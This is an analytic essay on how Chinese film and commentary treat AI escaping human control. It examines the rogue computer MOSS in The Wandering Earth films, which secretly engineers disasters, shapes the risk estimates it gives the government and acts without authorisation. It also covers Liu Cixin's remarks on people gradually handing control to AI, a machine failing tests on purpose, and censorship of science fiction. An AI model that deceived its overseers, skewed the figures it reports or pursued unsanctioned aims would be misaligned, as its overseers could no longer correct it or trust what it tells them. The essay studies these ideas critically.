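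If the probability of success, p, is zero, then pE is also zero, however much the Earth is worth. Liu Peiqiang's love for his son makes E larger but doesn't change the result. Anyone who accepts the estimate and puts even a small value on the store has to leave, so Liu must either dispute the estimate or refuse to decide by expected value.

The number turns out to be wrong, since the Earth survives, probably because the calculation left out the station. The beam from Sulawesi is too short by itself, so success is impossible unless someone burns the station to lengthen it, which would destroy the whole store. Whoever did the calculation seems to have treated the preservation of the station, which the seed plan calls for, as a fixed fact when it was a choice. This is an inference from the plot, which does not show the working.

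Who supplies p also matters. The government has the legal right to decide, but if it depends on MOSS for the estimate and MOSS reports zero, it has nothing left to decide. MOSS could then get its way without disobeying anyone. Nothing in the 2019 film suggests that MOSS skews its figures, but an official who wanted to keep real authority over such a machine would be wise to get a second estimate from another source.

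Some people reject the calculation altogether. They may think a government has no right to leave billions of its citizens to die for the sake of embryos, or at least no right to do so without telling them. The film seems to lean this way, but its human characters have made similar calculations. A lottery decided who could live underground. Liu Peiqiang, who burns MOSS for its cold calculation, had once made a similar choice about his wife. She was terminally ill when their son, Liu Qi, was small, and only one guardian could go with the boy to the underground city. Liu Peiqiang chose to end her treatment and gave the place to her father. Zairong Xiang, in an essay in the collection by Petrus Liu and colleagues, calls the film's explanation "cruelly rational". Liu Qi has hated his father for the decision ever since.

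### How the sequel changes the story

*The Wandering Earth 2*, a prequel to the 2019 film, opened on 22 January 2023 and makes it much harder to read MOSS as innocent. Most of its nearly three hours are about two disasters. *解构《流浪地球2》的意识形态密码* (2023), a commentary on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity, describes AI and digital life, with 550W at their centre, as a hidden thread beneath both.

The United Earth Government has chosen to move the planet and has banned the Digital Life Project, a rival plan to copy human minds into computers, where people could live on. In 2044, supporters of digital life use hijackers and a cyberattack to destroy the space elevator at Libreville, Gabon, and the space station above it. Several countries then lose faith in the engines.

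Tu Hengyu, a computer engineer on the Moon, is working on a test of engines meant to push the Moon away from the Earth. His young daughter, Yaya, has died, and he keeps a two-minute recording of her mind on an older quantum computer, the 550A. When a solar storm damages the new 550C that is supposed to run the test, he offers the 550A instead. The test succeeds and the world regains its confidence.

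After this, people hand over more and more of the work. A news bulletin in the film reports that the 550 series, making its own decisions, has built 5,321 engines in fourteen years, and that automation has replaced a great many industrial workers. Zhou Zhezhi, China's ambassador to the world government, remarks that sooner or later these machines will replace him and his colleagues too. People understandably come to depend on the machines, because there is little time to escape the Sun and the machines build faster than people can.

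550W is the most powerful of the series, and its makers intend it to run the new space station. It is also the first to hold something like a conversation with Liu Peiqiang. When he applies for a post on the station, hoping to win places underground for his wife and baby, 550W questions him about his family until he loses his temper. The questioning is a stress test tailored to each candidate. Liu destroys MOSS in the 2019 film, so this scene means that MOSS had learned how to provoke him seventeen years earlier.

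Tu Hengyu watches the outburst and thinks of his own child. He breaks into the room where 550W stands and uploads Yaya's recording so that the computer can generate the rest of a life for her. The engines on the Moon explode, and the Moon begins to fall towards the Earth. The authorities arrest him, but then have to release him because they need his help to restart the internet, which the government has also banned. Without it, the government cannot fire thousands of engines at once. Before he drowns in a flooded data centre in Beijing, he copies his mind into 550W's network. There he finds Yaya, and the two restore the last server in time.

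The machine that seems to have caused the disaster also contains the dead man and the dead child who prevent the end of the world. In Liu Cixin's novel *China 2185*, a copied human mind also gets into a network that runs everything. The novel's citizens make this possible because they respect the rights of six dead people, while Tu Hengyu does it out of grief, so the danger doesn't get in by force in either case. But the film portrays digital people more sympathetically than the young Liu Cixin did, and its danger comes from the computer that holds the copied humans instead of from the humans themselves.

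That move comes in a mid-credits scene, when 550W, which now calls itself MOSS, speaks to the digital Tu Hengyu. "550W" roughly spells "MOSS" when turned upside down, as iiab.live's *The Wandering Earth 2* notes. MOSS claims a part in every major crisis, including those of 2044 and 2058 and others still to come, such as the Jupiter crisis of the 2019 film. A user review on Peliplat, *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, translates its reason as "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you."

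If this is true, MOSS is a rogue AI by any definition, because no government asked for the attacks or the falling Moon. People also lost control of MOSS, since they could not correct a system they did not know was acting. This loss of control is worse than a locked door on a space station because the victims still believed they were in charge.

It also undermines the calculation in the 2019 film. Comparing S with pE assumes that the danger arose independently of whoever is choosing how to respond. If MOSS had a hand in Jupiter's surge, then it made p small and later cited that low value as the reason to leave. Its estimate could still be correct, but people would have good reason not to trust its advice on whether to abandon Earth.

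The confession may not be fully reliable, because the film shows very little of how MOSS did what it says it did. The 550W did not exist in 2044, so either an earlier machine in the series acted then or MOSS can somehow reach back in time. The film hints at the second explanation, since messages from the future arrive before the crises. No one explains how a computer could increase Jupiter's gravity. A sceptical viewer could decide that MOSS exaggerates, but it is more natural to take the scene as preparation for another film.

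MOSS's motive also resembles that of the seed plan. MOSS still talks about continuing human civilisation, and it seems to leave open a digital existence for people under its rule. The seed plan also preserved civilisation, as embryos and libraries, while leaving the living to die. MOSS has taken an emergency measure that humans approved only as a last resort and made it general policy. The difference is that a council of frightened people agrees to the ark in 2075, whereas nobody in 2044 or 2058 has agreed to anything of the kind.

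The authorities approved the sequel in July 2021, shooting began that October, and the first trailer appeared in August 2022, all before ChatGPT, so a Chinese film about an AI that secretly engineers catastrophes was in production within the period of interest. The 2021 approval may not have covered the scene in the credits, but officials also had to pass the finished film. From 2019 until the sequel's release in 2023, audiences knew MOSS only as a machine under orders. The sequel is therefore rather stronger evidence that fiction was a tolerated channel for stories about rogue AI, and the 2019 film is weaker evidence than its red-eyed computer suggests.

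### Interpretations of MOSS and the makers' own remarks

The blame also shifts between the films. If MOSS is only following orders in the 2019 film, viewers may ask who gave them, but the answer is safe for a Chinese censor. In the essays by Petrus Liu and colleagues, Laura Trajber Waisbich notes that the world government appears as a French-speaking official whom the audience hears but never sees. In the same collection, María Amelia Viteri-Burbano and Jesse Crane-Seeber describe the British and French members of the ruling council as distant, aloof and eager for the safest course. No Chinese leader orders the abandonment of the Earth, and Chinese rescuers keep trying to save it after the foreign official gives up. The sequel avoids even the slightly awkward question of who gave the orders by having MOSS itself cause the disasters.

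Waisbich reads the film as a reminder that initiative and free will distinguish people from machines. This describes the ending well, but it gives people a little too much credit, since for most of the film the government shows no more initiative than MOSS. Xiang focuses on the fire, and reads the film as starting from great faith in technology and finally falling back on hope and human hands, which "set the dehumanized/ing machine on fire". Yet the rescuers still rely on a bigger machine, an engine taller than Everest, so the film can hardly be objecting to technology as such, only to a machine making the final decision.

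Petrus Liu takes a philosophical version of this complaint from the critic Amir Khan, that the film treats technology as a fetish, as if every problem were one invention away from a solution. Khan himself adds that in this story the inventions already exist, and people lack the will to act together. That fits MOSS rather well, since it can calculate what the engines will do but is poor at predicting that hundreds of exhausted drivers will turn round because a schoolgirl asks them to.

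Some interpreters of the sequel treat the whole film as MOSS's work. The Peliplat reviewer noticed only on a second viewing that it begins and ends with a close-up of the red dot in a surveillance camera. The dot fills the frame, so MOSS seems to be watching the audience as well as the characters. Captions throughout the film count down to disasters that none of the characters could know about. On a Marxist reading, these captions are MOSS's own, and MOSS provides one danger after another to keep the species alive, because human beings cooperate only against an outside danger and would otherwise turn on one another.

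The idea is attractive, and it helps explain why each catastrophe in the film is followed by a display of international unity. It is harder to reconcile with MOSS's statement that destruction is the best course. Even on the most generous interpretation, MOSS would still be rogue despite sharing humanity's aim, because it would be pursuing that aim by means that nobody authorised and nobody could stop.

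Other critics saw the sequel as mainly about politics. According to the Wenxuecity commentary, the film's "ideological code" is its version of *tianxia*, a Confucian idea of world order with China at the centre, which the commentary equates with Xi Jinping's slogan of a "community of common destiny for mankind". In the film, America backs an ark, Russia wants to deal with the Moon, China proposes the engines, and the world chooses the Chinese plan. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Wandering Earth II* pays a little more attention to technology, discussing how people can balance it with humanity alongside questions about cooperation between states. Neither treats the film mainly as a warning about AI, and scholars had read *China 2185* in much the same way.

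Frant Gwo's remarks do not establish what he meant MOSS to be. He has said that James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* made him want to direct science fiction. Its villain, Skynet, is an AI that sets out to exterminate humanity and sends its agents back through time, so he certainly knew the classic story of an AI turning on humans. The credits scene of his sequel includes both extermination and tampering with time. But he may have admired *Terminator 2* mainly for its action. When Gwo explained how he adapted Liu Cixin's novella, he talked about feeling and spectacle. He said the novella looks at events from a god's height over thousands of years, and a film that spent two hours explaining such a world would turn into a science lecture. He therefore kept the setting and built the story around characters and emotions. A plot about a father who must get past a computer to save his son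 suits that approach, so Gwo could have chosen it without intending to express a view about computers.

In 2023, according to the Wenxuecity commentary, he said that Chinese science fiction films were 25 to 30 years behind Hollywood, but that new technology could help close the gap within about ten years. Chinese companies had made about 75 per cent of the effects in the first film and 90 per cent in the second. In these remarks he treats technology as something China needs to catch up on, and he gives no opinion about whether a real AI might escape control.

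In a flash-forward in the sequel, an elderly Zhou Zhezhi takes part in an uprising against MOSS that nobody mentions in the 2019 film. This leaves Gwo room to say more on screen. The first half of *The Wandering Earth 3* is due in Chinese cinemas on 6 February 2027.

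## What Liu Cixin has said about AI in public

For about ten years, interviewers have asked Liu Cixin for his opinion of AI in front of students, investors, foreign readers and officials. His answers are more direct evidence of his views than the films are. He speaks as someone who likes technology and wants more of it, but he has several times described humans losing control to AI, including twice before the end of 2018.

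### A takeover that nobody notices

His earliest description of this, and one of the fullest, is *The Robot Revolution Will Be the Quietest One* (Liu, 2016), published in English on 7 December 2016 in *Turning Points*, a New York Times magazine about the year ahead. Liu declared it his duty as a science fiction writer to warn humanity that the robot revolution had begun. His subject was the driverless car. Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, recounts that a Tesla on autopilot had collided with a lorry in Florida that May, killing the Tesla's driver, yet people went on adopting the technology.

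Liu's argument starts with driverless cars, which people do not recognise as robots because films have taught them to expect a human shape. The cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, so passengers learn to trust machines over people in general. They then let robots into health care, policing, defence and education, each time without much thought. Drivers lose their jobs first, followed by accountants, lawyers, doctors and researchers, until perhaps a tenth of the population or less is employed. Once machines can make even the intuitive leaps that people call genius, people fall into a kind of learned helplessness.

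He then sees two possible futures. In the bad one, those who control the AI are in endless conflict with everyone else and may end up living in a gated community guarded by armed robots. In the good one, governments have planned ahead, almost everybody lives on welfare, and people fill their days with art, sport and fantastic clothes, as aristocrats once did. He adds that, unlike the aristocrats, who ruled nations, these people have become AI's "docile, fabulously pampered pets", because the machines do all the thinking, and they know as little about its plans for them as a poodle on the way to the groomer.

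In this story, people lose control in the good future. It is much less clear that the AI is rogue. It has its own plans, but it has not disobeyed anybody, because people gradually handed over their authority.

China has blocked the New York Times website since 2012, so few mainland readers can have seen the essay there. Within two years, Liu repeated its main idea in China at a private event held by IDG Capital, an investment firm that had made him its "chief imagination officer". 林 (2018) reported the talk in *科幻作家刘慈欣:AI何时控制人类?*, published on 31 October 2018 by Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the state newspaper Global Times.

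Liu used the example of wheat to discuss when AI would control humans. The popular history *Sapiens* suggests that wheat domesticated people as much as people domesticated wheat. Farmers water it, plough for it and kill its pests, which helps it multiply. In a sense the wheat controls them without their realising it. Liu said that AI's control of humans had perhaps already quietly begun.

The comparison makes his claim more modest than the essay's, but also harder to dismiss. Wheat controls farmers only because they cannot give it up without going hungry, and a society could come to depend on AI in the same way even if the AI had no goals.

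Liu told the same audience that real AI was still a long way off. He did not count AlphaGo, which had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go, because it had only done what it was best at. A truly intelligent machine, he said, would lose to Ke, fly into a rage and hit him over the head with the board. Or it would be able to pass the Turing test but fail on purpose. The second example describes a practical difficulty, because tests are of little use on a machine that hides what it can do.

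He also thought that public worry about AI was slightly misdirected. People feared mass unemployment and riots, and hoped for an arrangement where machines did most of the work and everybody lived well. Liu considered the second outcome darker. Societies had often been through riots and carried on. 林 records little of his reasoning about the comfortable outcome, but Liu explained it more fully the following spring.

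On 18 May 2019 (Recall This Book, *刘慈欣访谈中文版 Cixin Liu with Pu Wang (in Chinese)*, 2019), Liu was at Brandeis University in the United States to receive an honorary doctorate. Plotz published an English version of their conversation in *To Reach the Pure Realm of the Imaginary*. Liu predicted that virtual reality, AI and the internet would one day satisfy almost every human desire, and that civilisation would then turn inward and lose its wish to explore. He imagined an Earth with its forests restored and nobody in sight, only a huge cave containing a supercomputer, in which ten billion people lived happily. "For me, this happiness is horrible," he said. The people in the cave have no evident ruler, and a machine would not need to take power from them because they have stopped wanting to go anywhere.

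### Why he does not want to slow down

Despite his warnings, Liu opposed limits on research. In September 2018, weeks before the report of his IDG talk, he spoke at New York University's Shanghai campus. Shine's *Sci-fi author speaks of our shared destiny* reports that he opposed setting up any forbidden zones in science and said that hindering science was a bigger risk than the drastic development of a particular technology.

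Liu told German audiences much the same that October. Wang, who travelled with him as his translator, quotes him in *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future* as saying that the greatest danger of science and technology "is to stop its development". Liu admitted that Chinese intellectuals disagreed, but argued that everything on Earth eventually ends and that only technology offers a way out. He also thought it responsible to show readers the worst possibilities so that they could prepare for them.

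These positions are compatible, but the argument from the end of the Earth supports less than it seems to. Stopping science forever might well doom humanity, but slowing one technology for twenty or thirty years would make almost no difference on a timescale set by the death of planets. Someone who wanted a pause in AI alone could accept nearly everything Liu said in Germany.

Liu expected AI to become very capable. He spoke of the time "when" AI exceeds human intelligence as he accepted the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's award for imagination in Washington on 8 November 2018, and said imagination might then be people's only remaining advantage. The text of the speech, with the original Chinese, appears in *刘慈欣克拉克奖获奖感言* (Gelonghui, 2018).

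During the COVID-19 pandemic, Liu listed the same prospect among the crises to prepare for. NewPages' *At Chinese Literature Today* quotes his interview with Okuma Yuichiro, in which he asked what would happen if a breakthrough made AI smarter than humans, or if medicine let people live forever. He said that no person or country was truly thinking such things through, and that only science fiction sometimes considered them. He had made almost the same complaint about aliens in 2015.

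Liu said fiction had a special role because everyone else neglected the subject. He did not suggest that anyone had forbidden it, but a writer living in China might be reluctant to say so even if he believed it. His remark therefore can't settle whether fiction was a tolerated outlet for a subject restricted elsewhere. It also overstates the neglect, since the Chinese cabinet's 2017 plan had at least promised to study "robot alienation".

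### The years of the chatbot

Liu made his most reassuring statement about AI on 31 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, on a live stream with Michael Yu Minhong, founder of the education company New Oriental. Qu reports in *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT* that Liu said ChatGPT would affect human existence and society but would not lead to AI ruling humans, as happens in science fiction. He had used it to help with a speech because he was running out of time.

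Liu was talking about ChatGPT and the kind of AI rule that science fiction usually portrays, whereas in 2018 he described people slipping into dependence, so his remark is not necessarily a retreat from his talk to the investors. His use of a machine to write a speech because he was too busy is also quite a good example of what he described in 2016.

Liu was mild again in an April 2024 interview for Global Times' English-language readers, *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity’s future with AI*. He expected AI to replace human work in many fields in the short term. In the long term, he said, its intelligence might approach or even surpass that of people and profoundly change how they live, organise society and understand the world. He called himself a firm optimist about humanity's future, and warned against becoming complacent with the comforts of life on Earth. Most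 of the discussion of AI was about his own work as a writer, and he said that AI might replace him before he could write about it.

He returned to that worry at a Beijing forum in December 2024. In China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025), he suggests that his generation of science fiction authors may be the last whose work is undoubtedly human. Later writers might still write without AI, but would struggle to prove it.

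### The forum of 28 March 2026

Liu made his starkest remarks at the 2026 China Science Fiction Convention, an event with official backing. The China Association for Science and Technology and Beijing's city government co-hosted it, according to People's Daily's *China's sci-fi industry enters new stage of high-quality development* (2026). There, the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, a state-linked body with its own Communist Party secretary, ran a forum on science fiction and technology. More than 200 people from science, science fiction and industry attended, according to Li and Lin's *科幻与技术的双向赋能* (2026).

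Liu shared the stage with Zhou Hongyi, founder and chairman of the security company 360, and Zhang Shuangnan, an astrophysicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mi Lei, a venture capitalist, chaired. *现实的引力与想象的边界* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an edited transcript of the discussion. Mi began by saying that many people had started giving their work to "lobsters", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks for its user. He asked Liu whether handing brainwork to AI was evolution or degeneration, and whether AI would eventually make humans obsolete.

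Liu replied that people would first give AI repetitive and fairly unimportant work. AI would then gradually become involved in more important decisions, until it had taken over much or even most of human work, decision-making and the running of society. He called this a road of no return (不归路). AI might well return people's power if they wanted it back, but they might no longer want it, and could no longer do the work if they took it. By then, he said, the world would be outside human control and civilisation would no longer belong mainly to humans, so there would be little point in asking whether this was evolution.

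The machine in this account is perfectly obedient. It gives back whatever people ask for, and the off switch presumably works. People have still lost control, because they can no longer use the power they get back. Nobody is locked out, unlike the astronaut whom MOSS locks out of a control room. The closest parallel in Liu's fiction is the ruinous shutdown at the end of *China 2185*.

Zhang disagreed. He saw technology as a way to make up for human defects. Vehicles help people who cannot run fast enough, and AI helps those whose memory or intelligence falls short. He used AI every day, had built a "lobster" to act as his teaching assistant, and felt that he and AI were evolving together. He did not believe that AI would replace or threaten humanity, whose place would rest on curiosity, imagination and the creativity that comes from them. He thought people would solve any challenges AI brought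 once they had recognised them.

Zhang's last point assumes that people will still be able to solve problems after years of leaving them to AI, which Liu had denied. Zhang himself later gave a reason to doubt it. He said that researchers and programmers become experts by first doing basic work, and wondered where future experts would come from if nobody needed to do that work any more. On problems he had designed, he considered AI much stupider than himself, because he could judge its answers, but more capable than his students. If those students never acquire his judgement, nobody in the next generation will be able to check AI's answers.

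Zhou described how the same thing might happen in software, partly from his own experience. When he started programming with AI, he couldn't edit the code alongside it, so he handed the editing over. It then wrote more than he had time to read. He was also managing several AI programmers at once and could not keep up. He said skilled architects were still necessary for now, but people would eventually have to leave AI to write, review and maintain code. They would delegate part of the work at first and then, without noticing, all of it, until they had lost the ability to write code. Programs like OpenClaw already write their own tools when they cannot find one online, and may throw them away after use. Only AI could manage so much short-lived code, and humans might lose control of software.

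Zhou sells security software and AI products, so he has some interest in making AI sound powerful and risky. But his account is more specific than Liu's, and an outsider could check parts of it by measuring how much new code a company's engineers still read. Zhou did not want to stop AI development either. He argued that human civilisation might decline without AI, because civilisation needs scientific breakthroughs that people have not managed for many years.

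Mi hoped for a way out in which carbon-based humans and silicon-based machines would evolve into a single form of intelligence. Liu thought that people might be telling themselves this for comfort. He compared AI to a high-speed train that never stops. It would pass people in an instant, before they had time to climb aboard, and the gap would then grow rapidly. People would be so far behind in intelligence that adding a small human part to the machine might mean very little. He also thought the necessary brain–computer links were largely science fiction, because scientists know so little about how the brain forms memories or consciousness.

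### What he fears and what he would accept

Later that year Liu told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that he had a strong affection for AI. *Intelligenza Artificiale ed esplorazione spaziale* (Chen, 2026), an Italian version of the interview, gives his reasons. Liu said that humans evolved to survive in the wild and will never spread beyond the Earth with their present abilities, but that AI could help overcome those limits and achieve humanity's highest aims. He said the future AI points to might not belong to humans but would still have meaning.

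Liu can accept a civilisation that continues without humans in charge, if it goes on to explore the universe. Many people who worry about superintelligence regard that outcome as the disaster. His worst fear is stagnation, which is why the pampered pets of 2016 and the happy billions of 2019 trouble him. At the March forum he again warned that most people might sink into a comfortable world built by technology, and insisted that a future without interstellar travel would be dim, however pleasant it was.

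Liu is also reported to have made an even stronger statement of acceptance, but the report is doubtful. *Lưu Từ Hân cảnh báo tương lai nền văn minh Trái Đất*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that he told the convention on 28 March that humanity resembles the small program that starts a computer, loads the real operating system and then withdraws. The published transcript contains no such remark. He may have said it elsewhere that day, the transcript's editors may have cut it, or Kenh14 may have attributed someone else's remark to him.

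Some of his views conflict. In 2018 he told the investors that it would be terrifying if machines took over more and more of scientific research, the work that most needed people. By 2026 he was counting on AI to take civilisation where humans could not go. In 2019 the minds in the supercomputer horrified him. Yet at the forum he said that if he were writing "The Wandering Earth" now, he would add the option of uploading everyone into a small machine, which he called a reasonable choice. Perhaps he accepted uploading in this case because the people in the story would be escaping a dying Sun. He gave uploading as the story's link with AI and did not mention MOSS.

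His views on people losing work to AI have changed less. In both 2016 and 2026 he predicted the end of the rule that those who do not work shall not eat, and described two possible outcomes, social turmoil or a successful reorganisation of society. In 2018 he was sure that the successful reorganisation was worse, but by 2026 he found it hard to say which outcome was the dangerous one.

Liu reversed his position on merging with machines within months. Asked by People's Daily how to prepare for the singularity, the point at which AI rapidly overtakes human intelligence, he said the idea might be oversimplified. He said people still had options and could protect themselves, and that brain–computer interfaces would probably advance quickly alongside AI. "If we cannot beat it, we can join it," he says in Global Times' *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*. The same report, but not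 the Italian version, includes a much darker thought, that if AI passes the singularity while humans stay as they are, AI itself becomes the alien and the first question is survival.

Liu also regretted some of his novels' effects. In the Chinese text, *人民日報對話劉慈欣* (China Review News Agency, 2026), he says he put dark ideas into *The Three-Body Problem* to hold readers' attention, but people now take them for real laws of the universe. He felt as though he had lit a fire he could not control.

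### Whether official endorsement made him bolder

If Liu had been waiting for the official endorsement of October 2023, his warnings should be scarce before that date and plainer after it.

| Date | Audience | Language of publication | Source | Do people lose control to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | American newspaper readers | English | Liu | Yes, by delegating a little at a time |
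| September 2018 | Students in Shanghai | English | Shine | Not discussed; hindering science is the bigger risk |
| October 2018 | Investors in China | Chinese | 林 | Perhaps already, without noticing |
| May 2019 | American academics | English and Chinese | Plotz | Not directly; comfort ends exploration |
| Pandemic years | Readers of a literary journal | English | NewPages | Smarter AI is a crisis to prepare for |
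| May 2023 | Chinese live-stream viewers | English report | Qu | Not through ChatGPT |
| April 2024 | Readers of a state newspaper | English | Global Times | Not discussed; AI may surpass people |
| March 2026 | Specialists at a state-linked forum | Chinese | Mi and colleagues | Yes, with no way back |
| October 2026 | Readers of the Party's newspaper | Chinese, English, Italian | Global Times | Possibly, but people have defences |

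Two of his three clearest statements date from 2016 and 2018, well before the endorsement. His interview of April 2024, half a year after it, was among his mildest, and he softened again between March and October 2026, though nothing suggests that the authorities had become stricter. But his forum remarks are blunter than anything he had said before. In 2018 he said that control by AI had "perhaps" begun, while in 2026 he said there was no way back.

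Liu's tone probably became firmer partly because AI improved. In 2018 he thought real AI was far away, and by 2026 he sat beside two men who described giving AI their daily work. However, AI had also improved enormously before the 2023 live stream and the 2024 interview, in which he sounded relaxed.

The questions he was asked explain more. Mi asked him outright whether AI would make humans obsolete. Global Times mostly asked about writing, and the reassurance on the live stream was about one chatbot. Even the reversal on merging may come partly from the conversation. In March he was contradicting an enthusiast who thought merging was inevitable, while in October a reporter asked how people should prepare, and he needed something to suggest.

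The record is also uneven. Mi and colleagues printed an entire discussion, while Shine published only two or three sentences on AI. Short reports can also make his statements sound milder. 世界新聞網's *360集團周鴻禕：未來全球將誕生百億個「龍蝦」智能體* (2026), relaying the Shanghai outlet The Paper, reports Liu as saying that the world would no longer be under humans' "absolute" control, but leaves out the road of no return. Reports may have omitted earlier warnings too. According to RADII's *Liu Cixin Reviews New Film Adaption of His ‘The Wandering Earth’*, Chinese state television interviewed him about *The Wandering Earth 2* on 5 February 2023, a natural occasion to discuss MOSS. China Daily's *Written in the stars* (2025) presents his thoughts on how AI might influence humanity in a video without a transcript.

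Permission to discuss the subject may have changed who hosted Liu more than what he said. His plainest remarks in Chinese before 2023 came at a private event for investors. In 2026 a state-linked institute hosted him, its chairman asked whether AI would make humans obsolete, and a journal on the platform of the institute's parent association published his answer.

The 2018 talk is some evidence against the idea that fiction was allowed more freedom than nonfiction to discuss AI escaping human control. Liu was speaking as himself about the real world, and a state newspaper's website put the question of when AI would control humans in its headline, with his answer that it had quietly begun. This is only one case, though, and Liu was a celebrated novelist who mixed his warning with jokes about a machine hitting a Go champion over the head. Editors may have allowed him the same freedom they allowed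 his fiction, and a scientist or journalist making the same claim might not have had it.

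## How Chinese authorities have controlled and promoted science fiction

In 2018, Liu Cixin told investors that AI might already control people, and he needed only a host and an editor to do so. A film-maker who wants to show the same idea in cinemas needs the state's approval before shooting and again before release. The rules for books are looser, and the rules for online films were looser still in the middle of the period. If officials had objected to stories about AI escaping human control, they could have stopped them most easily in cinemas.

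### How films and books get approval

Since 1 March 2017 the Film Industry Promotion Law has governed films made for Chinese cinemas, replacing a similar system of review under regulations from 2002. China Justice Observer (2016) summarises the law in English. A Chinese producer goes through five steps:

1. Before shooting, the producer files an outline of the story with the national film authority or a provincial one. A story that involves the military, diplomacy, national security, religion or ethnic groups requires the full script.
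2. If the authority finds nothing forbidden, it publishes the basic details of the project and issues a certificate.
3. The producer makes the film and submits the finished version. At least five experts assess it, and the authority has 30 days to decide.
4. If the authority approves the film, it issues a release permit and announces the fact. If it refuses, it writes to the producer with its reasons, which it does not have to publish. It may call in other experts if the producer disputes the first group's opinion, and the producer can also appeal and then sue.
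5. The permit's emblem goes at the start of the film. If the producer changes the content afterwards, the film needs another review.

Officials probably asked for full scripts of both *Wandering Earth* films, because both include soldier heroes and quarrelling governments. The sequel was approved in July 2021, before shooting, presumably as part of the early steps. The scene in which MOSS confesses had to pass the third step.

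The law forbids eight categories of content, none of which mentions AI. They include material that endangers national unity, distorts the nation's history, promotes superstition, disturbs social order, or plays up violence and terror. The last category covers anything that other laws prohibit. An official could probably have interpreted one of these categories broadly enough to block a film about a murderous computer. But the law also promises state support for films that spread scientific knowledge, so the film's producer could have asked for that support.

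The order of the steps encourages producers to remove anything doubtful long before the experts watch the film, because the release permit is decided after the money has been spent, about $50 million for the 2019 film. When the law passed, the film scholar Ding Yaping told Guangming Daily (2016), a national newspaper, that government supervision would now focus more on this permit. Anyone who shows a film without one risks a fine of ten to twenty times the proceeds. Producers can't avoid the requirement by going to foreign festivals, because a finished film needs its permit before it can enter one. In 2024 the regulator required even short films to register first, as Global Times' *China requires pre-registration for short films screening overseas* reports.

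Films made for the internet were a partial exception. According to Han Kun Law Offices (2016), a Chinese firm, they needed no release permit, and the video sites did their own reviews. Producers made 437 internet films in 2014 and 622 in 2015, and used the freedom to cover subjects that included ghosts, crime, soft pornography and time travel. A film-maker whose story about AI might have trouble with the censors therefore had another outlet in those years, though a much poorer one than the cinema.

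Publishing houses do most of the checking of novels themselves. No panel of outside experts reads an ordinary manuscript, but editors have strong reasons to be careful because publishers need a state licence and depend on the state for book numbers. Publishers must notify the authorities in advance only about books on certain sensitive subjects. These include the lives of national leaders and the Cultural Revolution (the decade of political violence that Mao Zedong began in 1966), but not artificial intelligence. Writers can also post stories online without a publisher. *Healthy Words*, a 2014 ChinaFile article, describes a good deal of unpublished science fiction as freely available there, with readers trying to evade the censors.

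The Communist Party's Central Publicity Department, which is responsible for propaganda, has directly overseen both books and films since March 2018. *Internalization of External Propaganda* (Lin, 2025), which describes the change, appeared in a Taiwanese military journal that is openly hostile to the Party. *The Wandering Earth* opened less than a year after the change, so the officials who approved the film and its portrayal of MOSS worked for that department. They are unlikely to have approved it through inattention.

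### From "spiritual pollution" to *The Three-Body Problem*

Chinese science fiction flourished in the late 1970s and early 1980s, during Deng Xiaoping's first reforms, until the Campaign Against Spiritual Pollution drove it out of favour. ChinaFile's *The Fantastic Truth About China* dates the campaign to 1982, though it began in October 1983, and reports that officials objected to science fiction as a foreign-influenced indulgence. Robots were already stock characters, so some of the stories that vanished probably contained them. Neither ChinaFile nor The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that also mentions the ban, gives fear of machines as a reason. The campaign shows that officials can turn against the entire genre at once, in which case stories about AI would disappear too.

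In 2011 the broadcasting regulator discouraged time travel on television. Its objection had nothing to do with AI. It was criticizing popular dramas in which a modern person wakes up at an imperial court, which it accused of treating history frivolously and encouraging superstition. ThePrint's *Dark tale of China’s sci-fi industry*, an opinion column, reports that many scriptwriters have avoided the theme since. The guidance was not a general ban, though. Online films were still using time travel in 2016, and *The Wandering Earth 2*, in which messages from the future reach the present, passed the full cinema review. The regulator seems to have disliked how time travel let writers treat China's past, which is not an issue in a film about 2044.

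The best-known change to a Chinese science fiction novel also concerns the past. In English, *The Three-Body Problem* opens during the Cultural Revolution, with the violence that makes its heroine despair of humanity. In the Chinese book, this material comes halfway through, and The Standard reports that the translator, Ken Liu, was told it had been buried there. The publishing side did this out of caution, and no official is on record as having demanded it. The editors did not change the sophons, the aliens' intelligent spying machines. They also kept the Cultural Revolution material in the book, and ChinaFile doubts that a realist novel could have included so harsh an account of the period.

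Other writers changed or lost their work for similar reasons:

- Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" describes a state that permits only a shrinking list of "healthy words". The magazine *Science Fiction World* published it in 2005 with the action moved to New York, to make the point about Chinese censorship less obvious. The English translation later moved it to "the Capital of the State".
- Han Song's *Taiwan Drifts* imagines the island breaking loose and floating towards a collision with the mainland. ChinaFile mentions it as it explains that much of his work has not appeared in the People's Republic.
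- Chan Koonchung's *The Fat Years* (2009), which also has no mainland edition, is about a brutal crackdown that the whole population has forgotten.

Readers can easily identify the policy or event behind each of these fantasies. One satire, by an anonymous user of a Chinese social media site, has both a recognizable target and a rogue AI. In it, an upgrade to the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet, becomes self-aware and starts to censor words uncontrollably. The state founds a ministry to fight the software, but the ministry fails, and by 2025 the only term left online is "sensitive word".

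The story, which was circulating by 2014, is a clear example of loss of control, but a state publisher would be very unlikely to print it because of its joke about censorship. A censor could reject the whole story over that joke without having any opinion about whether software might one day disobey.

### Official favour, from 2015 to the 2020 guidance

Chinese authorities began promoting science fiction in earnest after Liu Cixin won the Hugo Award in August 2015. The following month Li Yuanchao, then China's vice-president, met writers of popular science and science fiction in Beijing. The China Association for Science and Technology, the state-backed national body for scientists, launched the China Science Fiction Convention in 2016.

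Writers who accepted this official attention sometimes had to use official language. In November 2017 the novelist Chen Qiufan gave the opening speech at the Chinese Nebula Awards, which ChinaFile says he wrote with the organisers. He told the audience that science fiction must grasp what Xi Jinping had put forward and help to "tell the China story". Officials and academics then showed off Chinese technology, including an AI program that rated people's beauty. ChinaFile concluded that the censors were keener to co-opt the genre than to repress it.

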